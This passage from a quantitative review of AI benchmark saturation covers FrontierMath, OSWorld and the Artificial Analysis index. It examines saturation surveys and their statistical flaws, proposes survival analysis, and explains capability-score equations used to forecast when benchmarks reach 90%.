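The errors affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%, about eight times Epoch AI's early estimate. The original reviewers could easily miss a wrong answer unless they solved the problem independently, which takes a researcher in the right field several hours for a typical problem and days for the hardest. The audit may have happened when it did because models had become good enough for their disagreements with the answer key to count as evidence.

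The audit makes Tier 4's score history hard to interpret. If about a third of the problems had answer keys that no correct solution could match, the highest possible score on the old version was about 67%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solved problems, originally scored as 38%, would then be 18 out of about 32, or 56%. On the new version, which has 41 private problems, OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8%. By this rough estimate, repairs to the test account for about 18 of the 50 points that the best score gained between March and June 2026.

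GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%) in September. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved all of them on September 29, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. With so few problems, one answer can change the date a threshold is passed by months. henry gives Claude Fable 5 90.2% where OpenAI gives it 87.8%, a difference of one problem. By henry's figure, Tier 4 passed 90% in June instead of September.

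Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated when Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. This standard is cumulative, so a problem counts as solved if any model has ever got it right in any run. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three problems by this standard, all using assumptions they had not justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. But in the spring, GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently solved another Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that cut out much of the work.

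OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, which may have helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared results on the problems OpenAI could see with results on those Epoch AI had held back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 accessible Tier 4 problems and 55% of the 20 held-back ones. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the held-back ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, but the Tier 4 groups were too small to reveal a modest advantage from access.

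In September 2026 Epoch AI released a successor with 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved. To solve one, a model has to write a proof that a computer can check. Astra solved two (3%) on a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

### OSWorld and the problem of scoring agents

OSWorld gives a system control of a computer running Linux and asks it to do an ordinary task, such as duplicating two slides in a presentation. A script then checks the machine's state. At release in April 2024, the best model solved 12.24% of the 369 tasks and people solved 72.36%, according to *OSWorld*, the paper that introduced the test. Most evaluators leave out eight tasks that need a Google account, so the usual total is 361.

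An agent's score depends heavily on the software around the model. When the benchmark's builders reran many systems for XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% on its own, depending on how many steps it could take. Inside two agent frameworks, which organize a model's work and can add other models to it, o3 scored 53.1% and 56.0%. The 47-point difference between the worst and best setups for this one model is larger than the rise in the benchmark's best score from its original level to 56%, which took 15 months. The 50% date in the table is when systems using such frameworks reached that score. The best general model without one, Claude 4 Sonnet, was still at 43.9%.

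The tasks changed as well. XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours checking them before release, but users still reported about 300 problems. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts rejected correct solutions. About ten people spent two months on repairs, and the repaired tasks came out in July 2025. Epoch AI found that another 10% of the instructions had changed since then, so a rising score could partly reflect easier or fairer tasks.

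In its review, Epoch AI also questioned how well the test measures its intended skill, using a graphical interface. A system can do about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with Python scripts. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors.

AI systems passed OSWorld's human baseline in early 2026. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5% and GPT-5.4 at 75%. The baseline comes from students who worked on the original tasks, some of which were faulty, so people might well score higher on the repaired ones. In August the best agent reached 90.2%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. That 4.2-point lead is within the noise, which the standard-error formula puts at 4.7 points for 361 tasks. If the benchmark's error rate is still near 10%, the ceiling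 is near 90%. OSWorld had probably saturated by August, 28 months after its release.

The next generation of agent tests has the same difficulties. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, each with many checkpoints, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 5 fully completes 44.3% of the tasks but passes 77.7% of the checkpoints on average, so whether it has passed 50% depends on the measure used. Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from a run with modified tasks and grading, and Steel, which keeps another leaderboard, warns that the figure is not directly comparable with official results.

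Whether ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, counts as saturated depends on the test setup. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and called the test saturated. It used its own interface and changed two settings, which it says bring the setup closer to real use and do not target this test. With the organizers' standard setup, the same model scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Only the first score meets a 90% threshold for saturation.

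### Turnover in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index and changes the selection as models improve. None of the ten tests in version 4.0 (January 2026) carried over unchanged to version 5.0 (October 2026).

| Test in January 2026 | In version 5.0, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | dropped |
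| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | dropped |
| IFBench (following instructions) | dropped |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | dropped |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | dropped |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | dropped |
| Humanity's Last Exam | replaced by HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | replaced by version 1.1 |
| CritPt (research physics) | replaced by a hard subset of version 2 |
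| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | replaced by Terminal-Bench 4.0 |

Five tests had been added since January: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf for office work, FrontierCode 2.0 for changes to real software, and Terminal-Bench-Science for research tasks. The three office tests and Terminal-Bench 4.0 were added in intermediate versions.

How often an index replaces its tests overstates the speed of saturation, because an index can drop a test for other reasons. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam were far below the ceiling when the cleaner version replaced it. Concern about leaks can also be a reason to replace a test. Artificial Analysis (2026) says that 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or answers, and that the new AA-Omniscience leaves out public questions as well as saturated ones.

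Even a newly revised test may leave little room for higher scores. The second version of CritPt has 70 physics questions. At launch, seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis uses only the other 40. GPT-6 Astra already scores 72% on those.

The new tests are also small, which makes it hard to tell models with similar scores apart. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and the three leading models score 63%, 59% and 58%. By the simple formula, a lead could need to be as large as 16 points to exceed noise, although repeated runs and comparing models task by task would reduce that. The test cannot rank these models with confidence, even though their scores are far from the ceiling.

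Benchmark builders can still write tests on which the best models do badly, but doing so takes more expertise than it used to. GDPx, a set of professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, came out in November 2026 with a top score of 12%. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say that a task current models solve less than a fifth of the time needs an author with real knowledge of the field, to make sure it is hard for the right reasons. A low launch score does not show whether tasks are hard for those reasons or because they are unfair.

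### Useful lives under one rule

A 90% score is a crude threshold, but it applies to nearly all the tests in this history and the earlier one. Models took 20 months to reach it on each of GLUE and SuperGLUE, between 21 and 27 months on SQuAD 1.1, at least ten months on SQuAD 2.0, and about four years on ImageNet, by top-5 accuracy. The times for the newer tests are as follows.

| Benchmark | Best score at release | Months from release to 90% | Months from 50% to 90% |
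|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | 73 | about 12 |
| MMLU | 43.9% | 39 | 24 |
| MATH | 6.9% | 42 | 27 |
| HumanEval | 28.8% | 34 | 14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% | 24 | 20 |
| OSWorld | 12.2% | about 28 | about 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 20 | about 17 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | under 2% | at most 22 | at most 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% | more than 21 | more than 4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% | at most 16 | at most 7 |
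| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% | 14 | 3–6 |

By this measure, the useful lives of benchmarks have shortened since 2020 but not since 2016. The four tests from 2019 to 2021 all lasted at least 34 months, while the six later ones that have reached 90% lasted between 14 and 28. The language tests of 2016 to 2019 lasted about as long as the recent ones. The trend is even weaker under the human-baseline rule. Systems reached the human baseline in 10 months on GPQA Diamond and just under two years on OSWorld, compared with 10 to 27 months on the earlier language tests.

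Part of the apparent drop since 2020 in the time to reach 90% arises because newer tests have not existed long enough to show long times, as in Kiela and colleagues' chart. Of the six recent tests that have reached 90%, only GPQA Diamond is old enough to have taken as long as HumanEval's 34 months by December 2026.

Recent tests lasted as long as the old language tests, despite faster progress, because they were harder for models at the start. Scores on SuperGLUE and SWE-bench Verified both took 20 months to reach 90%, but they started at 71.5 on SuperGLUE and 33% on SWE-bench Verified, so they had to rise three times as far on SWE-bench Verified. Points on the two tests are not equivalent, but the different scales alone are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

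Initial difficulty explains much less about the differences among tests since 2020. MMLU and MATH came out within six months of each other, with starting scores of 44% and 7%, yet MATH lasted only three months longer. ARC-AGI-2 was deliberately made harder than ARC-AGI-1 but lasted less than a quarter as long. Tier 4 was much harder than the rest of FrontierMath, yet both passed 90% in the same year. A score near zero shows that the tasks are beyond current models, but not by how much.

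The last column of the table shows how long scores on each test took to rise from 50% to 90%, so different starting points don't affect the comparison. MMLU and MATH took about two years, and ARC-AGI-2 took seven months or less. FrontierMath took even less time, although the repairs account for some of that. The comparison is imperfect because scores rise through this range faster on tests whose tasks are about equally hard than on tests whose tasks vary widely in difficulty.

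General progress sped up in this period. On the capability score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without that kind of reasoning gained 6. If rising from 50% to 90% took the same capability gain on every test, the speedup alone would shorten the two years that MMLU and MATH took to about 11 months. ARC-AGI-2 took seven months, so the speedup would explain a large part of the difference. More targeted training or a narrower range of difficulty could explain the rest.

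Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, and cautions that it may be weaker where answers are harder to verify. Gaps in knowledge may also limit progress, since better reasoning is of limited help to a model that has never learned the relevant fact. On the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answers 78% of the reasoning questions but only 58% of the knowledge questions.

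## Surveys of many benchmarks at once

The sixteen benchmarks described above are all famous, which biases the sample, because a benchmark may become famous for lasting a long time or for saturating quickly. Surveys of dozens or thousands of benchmarks reduce this bias but record much less about each one. They all find that saturation is common. However, none measures how long benchmarks last, and their evidence on which designs last longer is weaker than their summaries suggest.

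### Score curves up to 2022

The largest survey is Ott and colleagues' *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. It covers 3,765 computer vision and language benchmarks, using results up to mid-2022 from Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of AI benchmark results.

Only 1,935 of these benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates, so nobody can say how fast scores rose on the rest. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Optimization pressure was therefore concentrated on a small minority of tests.

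The researchers then took every score history with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which report more than one metric. They used an algorithm to group the curves by shape.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

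A curve can go flat because scores have reached the ceiling, because methods have stopped improving, or because researchers have lost interest. Ott and colleagues name all three causes, but the shape of a curve can't distinguish them. Nobody has established the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so the survey uses the last record as the top of the scale. It expresses each new record as a share of the total gain:

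r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

If the successive records on a benchmark are 40%, 60% and 70%, the two advances account for two thirds and one third of the total gain, and progress seems to have stopped at 70%. A later score of 100% would reduce those shares to one third and one sixth, and the curve would end with its largest jump, half of the total gain.

Whether a benchmark is classed as stagnant or as a late burst therefore depends on when the data end. ARC-AGI-1, for example, would have looked stagnant in 2022, three years before models passed 90% on it. More than a fifth of the curves had already ended in a burst by 2022, so a forecaster who sees a flat curve has little reason to expect it to stay flat.

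These data mostly describe systems built for one task, so they are a poor guide to how fast today's general models saturate benchmarks. But they show that smooth growth was not the norm even then.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether the leading models can still be told apart by their scores on more recent tests. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and current leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old.

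Their saturation index uses the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of questions, n. The gap between the two scores is divided by its standard error to give R, and the index S follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie (R = 0), 0.37 when the gap between them is one standard error, and 0.02 when it is two. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors, and very high when S is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Fourteen of the 29 had very high saturation, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 373 studies of language model evaluation.

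The usual standard-error formula divides by n, but this one divides by √n, as if a test with 10,000 questions had only 100. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87% on 10,000 questions, the standard error of the gap is 4.5 points, R is 0.67 and S is 0.64. With the same scores on 198 questions, the number in GPQA Diamond, the effective size is about 14, the standard error is 12 points, R is 0.25 and S is 0.94. The larger test is therefore in the moderate group and the smaller one in the very high group.

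Akhtar and colleagues write the effective size as n^α, with α = 0.5 by default. Other values of α give very different results for this example.

| Effective test size | Index with 198 questions | Index with 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (α = 0, size ignored) | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| √n (α = 0.5, the default) | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| n (α = 1, the usual formula) | 0.42 | about 0 |

They chose the default because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the usual formula the very large ones would almost never count as saturated. Some adjustment may be justified, because questions that share a source and differences in prompts both add noise that the usual formula misses. But on the reading test DROP, the √n rule multiplies the standard error by about ten, whereas Miller's correction multiplied it by three.

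As a result, a high index does not mean that the leading models are statistically tied. On any test with more than about 116 questions, S can reach 0.7 even when the gap between the first and fifth models is significant by the usual formula. The count of 29 also depends on the settings. Akhtar and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into five groups, and only 23% stayed in the same group when α was changed to 0, 18% when it was changed to 1, and 48% when the third-best model replaced the fifth. Most of the others moved to a neighboring group. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, so the index is better for ranking benchmarks by how bunched their scores are than for counting how many have saturated.

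Errors in the input data matter less in the one case that is easy to check. The dataset lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which has 198. With the dataset's scores of 87.7% for the best model and 82.9% for the fifth, correcting the question count raises the index from 0.80 to 0.88, so the benchmark stays in the high group.

### Bunched scores below the ceiling

The index does not depend on how close scores are to a benchmark's ceiling. LiveBench, a test whose builders regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, although the leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation but still put LiveBench in their very high saturation group. MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test, has a lower index of 0.92, although its top five scores are between 98.2% and 99.2%. A developer could learn something from further gains on LiveBench, but MATH-500 has almost no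 room for any.

Leading models can have very similar scores even on tests where scores are low. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that models score between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, with as few as 3 points separating the top 15. If the first model scored 75% and the fifth 72% on such a test with 500 questions, the index would be 0.95.

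In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) used the index to compare types of task. Mathematics tests with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing tests also had a high index, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to a real limit, since people disagree about good writing and no model can satisfy every reader from the prompt alone. Inconsistent graders or a temporary lack of progress would produce the same pattern, so these scores can't confirm the explanation.

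In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately measure how well a benchmark distinguishes between all its models, not just the best five, and how much room for improvement remains. They collected scores for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They found 416 candidate benchmarks but kept only 158, mainly because they required scores from at least three models. τ²-Bench Telecom, a simulated customer-service test, scores 0.90 out of 1 for separation but only 0.11 for remaining room, so it can still separate strong models from weak ones even though the strongest have nearly finished it.

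This index has the opposite problem with test size, because its separation measure ignores the number of questions. It counts two models as different if their scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst scores. On HumanEval, with 164 programming problems and four models in the dataset, that threshold is smaller than one problem. HumanEval therefore gets a perfect score on that part of the measure, although a difference of one problem could easily be noise.

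### Which properties went with saturation

Twenty-three researchers recorded properties of the 60 benchmarks so that Akhtar and colleagues could test six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Multilingual tests less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
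| Human-written tests resist saturation better than synthetic or mixed ones | Grouped by method of construction | Expert-written tests less saturated, but the groups differ in age |
| Tests with fixed answer options saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 fixed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60, by age and citations | Older tests more saturated; popularity adds little once age is included |
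| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression model that predicts the index from all these properties plus test size and known errors. Age and test size had the most consistent effects. The model accounted for about 88% of the variation in the index.

The result on test size is weak evidence because the index formula includes size. With fixed scores, a larger n gives a lower S, as in the example above, so the regression would show an effect of size even if size didn't influence how models' scores develop. This also makes the 88% less impressive. Repeating the regression with α = 0, which removes size from the index, would show whether any effect remains. A larger test does measure small differences more precisely, but that already follows from the standard-error formula.

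The evidence that older benchmarks are more often saturated is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, as reported by *EvalSafetyGap*, 54.5% of benchmarks older than 60 months were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those younger than 24 months. Akhtar and colleagues described that trend as modest and not statistically significant. Even if all 60 benchmarks had been split evenly between the two age groups, the standard error of the difference would have been about 13 points, larger than the 11.6-point difference itself.

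The regression may have detected an effect of age that this simple comparison missed. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect to exposure, with developers' scores moving closer together the longer they work on an unchanging test. But older tests were also easier, because their builders wrote them for weaker models. The regression did not include initial difficulty, so the apparent effect of age may partly be an effect of difficulty.

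The choice of benchmarks could also distort the age trend. The survey included only benchmarks that appeared in at least five developer reports from 2022 or later, so it would usually miss a test that saturated quickly in 2019 and then fell out of use. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined the tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report, and found that developers tend to drop a test once their models do well on it. If short-lived tests are missing mostly from the older group, the true effect of age is larger than the survey suggests.

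Akhtar and colleagues credit only one design choice, having experts write the questions, with making benchmarks more resistant to saturation. This is plausible, because specialists can write harder questions and catch more errors, and Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* attributes GPQA's two useful years to its costly expert checks. But many well-known expert-written tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, are also recent, so they have had less time to saturate. The histories above don't clearly support the effect either. Models took at most 22 months to reach 90% on FrontierMath, which professional mathematicians wrote, but 39 months on MMLU, which students assembled. General progress was slower in MMLU's first years, which biases this comparison against FrontierMath, but the survey's comparison of old and new tests has a similar flaw.

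### Private test sets

The finding that private test sets give no protection has attracted the most interest, but its statistical basis, four benchmarks, is the weakest. In a random group of four from this dataset, the chance that none would be saturated is 6.5%. So even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, a comparison based on the number of saturated benchmarks would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing index values gives more statistical power, but a sample of four still can't rule out a large benefit from private test sets.

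In conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless list private test sets among the myths about preventing saturation. The data support only the weaker claim that secrecy does not reliably prevent it. Florian Brand extended the analysis to 118 datasets and also found no difference between public and private sets. The larger sample makes the result more credible, but its precision still depends on how many of the added datasets are private.

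There is also reason to expect the benefit to be small, because general improvement raises scores on secret questions too. Keeping questions private blocks contamination and makes it harder to train for the exact test, so it will extend a benchmark's useful life only to the extent that leaks and narrow training drive its scores. FrontierMath's Tier 4 kept all but two of its problems from the public, though not from OpenAI, and scores on it still passed 90% in 14 months.

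A private set can be valuable even if it saturates as fast as a public one, because its scores are easier to interpret. If models reach 90% on questions they can't have seen, the score is more likely to reflect ability. Researchers can detect this advantage by directly comparing results on leaked and fresh questions, but not from surveys of top scores.

### Benchmarks that have not yet saturated

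A saturation index describes a benchmark at one moment, so it doesn't show when the benchmark saturated. SuperGLUE was more than six years old when Akhtar and colleagues collected their data, but its scores had passed 90% after 20 months. A benchmark that saturated a month before the data were collected could have the same index. To learn how long benchmarks last, researchers need to know the date each one saturated and account for those that have not yet done so.

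Killed by LLM, a public project described in UMBC Center for AI's *Benchmarks that have been killed by LLM based systems* (2025), lists tests that language models have largely solved since 2018. An average lifetime calculated from such a list would be too short because the list leaves out benchmarks that models have not yet solved.

Surveys that include both groups can still mislead. Deveci and Ataman studied 52 benchmarks and found that models from at least one of the three developers had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 were from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from before 2023. They see this as a sign of rapid saturation and write that models had passed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025. But their numbers show that at least 10 of at most 37 such benchmarks, or more than a quarter, were still below 80%. The 2025 benchmarks had been out for less than eight months when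 the researchers gathered the scores in late August, so it is too early to tell how quickly they will saturate.

Statisticians call these incomplete lifetimes censored. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, can include them. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents the three standard tools of survival analysis. The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of cases that last beyond each point in time, the log-rank test compares two groups, and the Cox model relates the risk at each moment to several properties at once.

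The Kaplan–Meier curve is easy to calculate for the 11 newer benchmarks in the previous section, counting a benchmark as saturated at 90%. Each time a benchmark saturates, the method multiplies the estimate by the share of the remaining benchmarks that did not. A censored benchmark counts as remaining until its last observation, then drops out without lowering the estimate.

| Months since release | Benchmarks remaining | What happens | Estimated share lasting longer |
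|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11 | FrontierMath Tier 4 reaches 90% | 91% |
| 16 | 10 | ARC-AGI-2 reaches 90% | 82% |
| 20 | 9 | SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | 73% |
| 21 | 8 | Humanity's Last Exam leaves, still below 90% | 73% |
| 22 | 7 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 reach 90% | 62% |
| 24 | 6 | GPQA Diamond reaches 90% | 52% |
| 28 | 5 | OSWorld reaches 90% | 42% |

HumanEval, MMLU, MATH and ARC-AGI-1 saturated next, at 34, 39, 42 and 73 months. The estimated share of benchmarks still unsaturated first falls below half at 28 months, which is the median useful life. Leaving out Humanity's Last Exam would lower the median to 26 months, and treating it as saturated at 21 months would lower it to 24. Correcting for incomplete lifetimes has a small effect here because only one of the 11 is incomplete. The effect could be much larger in Deveci and Ataman's data, where almost half are incomplete.

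The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 83% for the share of benchmarks that last more than 24 months. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval assumes that the benchmarks are independent, and one strong model can saturate several at once. ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 may also have passed 90% somewhat earlier than the dates used here.

To find out which designs last longer, researchers could use a Cox model. It starts from the hazard, which here is the chance that a benchmark that has not yet saturated will do so in the next month:

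h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

In this formula, h₀(t) is the baseline hazard for a benchmark of age t, each x is a property such as private questions or expert writing, and each β measures that property's effect. If private questions had a hazard ratio, exp(β), of 0.5, a private benchmark would be half as likely to saturate in any given month as a public one of the same age and design. The properties can also change over time, which matters because a two-year-old test faced much stronger AI models in 2026 than in 2021. A regression that omitted this difference would attribute the effect of general progress to the test's design. Including the best available capability score as a property would help to separate the two effects.

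A study comparing how fast private and public benchmarks saturate would need far more data than the current surveys contain. If half of all benchmarks were private, the standard sample-size formula gives about 65 saturated benchmarks for an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.5. With only 4 private benchmarks in every 60, as in the survey by Akhtar and colleagues, researchers would need about 260 saturated benchmarks.

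Benchmarks go out of use for reasons other than saturation. The standard methods for estimating their lifetimes assume that a benchmark that drops out of the data had the same prospects as those that remain. The estimates will therefore be too long if developers stop reporting tests that their models have nearly saturated, and too short if they abandon tests on which they make no progress. A careful study would record why each score history ended. It would also count a benchmark only from the date it could have entered the sample, since a survey of tests in use in 2022 can't include those that had already disappeared.

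No survival analysis of benchmark lifetimes appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest work applies survival methods to other questions. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* uses a constant hazard to model how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) fits a Cox model to the steps of individual agent runs to estimate how much sooner an agent reaches the right answer after finding leaked test material online.

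*EvalSafetyGap* leaves open whether benchmark lifetimes are getting shorter and gives no half-life. It says an answer requires a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated score histories and estimates of uncertainty. The data from Ott and colleagues include dated histories for up to 1,935 benchmarks, but the histories end in mid-2022, before general models replaced most of the systems that produced those scores.

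## Statistical models that predict when a benchmark will saturate

Forecasters have no survival analysis to draw on, so they have to work from scores. One method is to extrapolate how fast the best models' capability scores rise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the equation behind this method, and Epoch AI uses the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

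### The capability-score equation

The equation predicts an AI model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This α is unrelated to the exponent in Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index. The function σ is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

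For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 5, the equation predicts scores of 12% for the original GPT-4, 28% for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96% for GPT-5. These predictions use Ho and colleagues' capability estimates of 1.60, 1.81 and 2.65, respectively.

To estimate these numbers, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings, but the fit can compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as each shares benchmarks with other models. The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

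The scores alone do not determine the scale or zero point for capability and difficulty. Predictions stay the same if every slope is doubled while every capability and difficulty is halved, or if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. That left 253 numbers to estimate, or about one for every five scores. On scores left out of the fit, predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

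The equation resembles item response theory, which testing experts use to estimate a person's ability from answers to individual questions. It is coarser because Ho and colleagues used averages for whole benchmarks, as question-level results are often unavailable. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the capability scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that item response theory treats errors as random apart from the effect of ability, whereas AI models' scores shift systematically with wording and settings.

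### How long scores take to rise

Turning the equation around gives the capability that a given score requires:

α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score))

The right-hand side is −ln 9 at a score of 10% and ln 9 at 90%. Capability therefore has to rise by 2 ln 9/α between those two scores. If the best models gain g units a year, the time in years is

T = 2 ln 9 / (αg) ≈ 4.39 / (αg)

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year from 2023 to late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, scores would take 4.39/(5 × 0.55) = 1.6 years, or 19 months, to rise from 10% to 90%. Uncertainty in this rate alone gives a range of 16 to 23 months.

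Difficulty does not appear in the formula. A harder benchmark starts its climb later, but the climb takes just as long. Difficulty does affect the useful life, which under a 90% rule is

useful life = (D − C₀)/g + ln 9/(αg)

where C₀ is the capability of the best model at release. If a benchmark with a slope of 5 comes out 0.55 units above the best model, that model scores 6%. Scores reach 50% after 12 months and 90% after about 22. Each further 0.55 units of difficulty adds a year, though the starting score would hardly show it.

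The formula assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. If wrong answer keys lower the ceiling to 92%, a raw score of 90% is 98% of the maximum, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 26 months instead of 19. Such errors can therefore change a forecast by almost as much as moving g from one end of its confidence interval to the other.

The shape of the curve near the ceiling is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the left-out scores equally well. In the example, going from 90% to 99% takes more than 10 months on the S-curve but about two on the straight line. The existing data don't show which is right, so forecasts of when a benchmark will reach 90% are safer than forecasts of when it will reach 99%.

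### The current rate of progress

The rate g has changed over time. Ho and colleagues found that April 2024 is the date that best divides the history into two straight trends. The best models gained 0.352 units per year before that date and 0.689 per year after it.

The Epoch AI index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the answer keys. For example, Epoch AI puts the error rate of the old FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, so a raw score of 38% counts as 63%. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one point equals 0.042 original units. This conversion puts GPT-4.5 at 136.7 points, close to its index score of 137.6.

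The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on this index, which equals about 0.59 units a year. The table shows the effect of each rate on a benchmark with a slope of 5.

| Period | Gain per year (units) | Months from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to April 2024 | 0.352 | 30 |
| April 2024 to late 2025 | 0.689 | 15 |
| 2023 to late 2025, one trend | 0.55 | 19 |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 0.59 | 18 |

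Even a short extrapolation of the index is uncertain. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI calculated a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 points for a new frontier model on January 1, 2027, a range equal to almost nine months of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about 6 points above the trend line and right at the top of the interval for that month.

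Part of that jump may come from changes in method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies a weakness in this version. An S-curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so the analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, using 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied capability by 0.46 units, or about nine months of progress. As more benchmarks saturate, more of the index's data will consist of perfect scores.

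### Slope and difficulty spread

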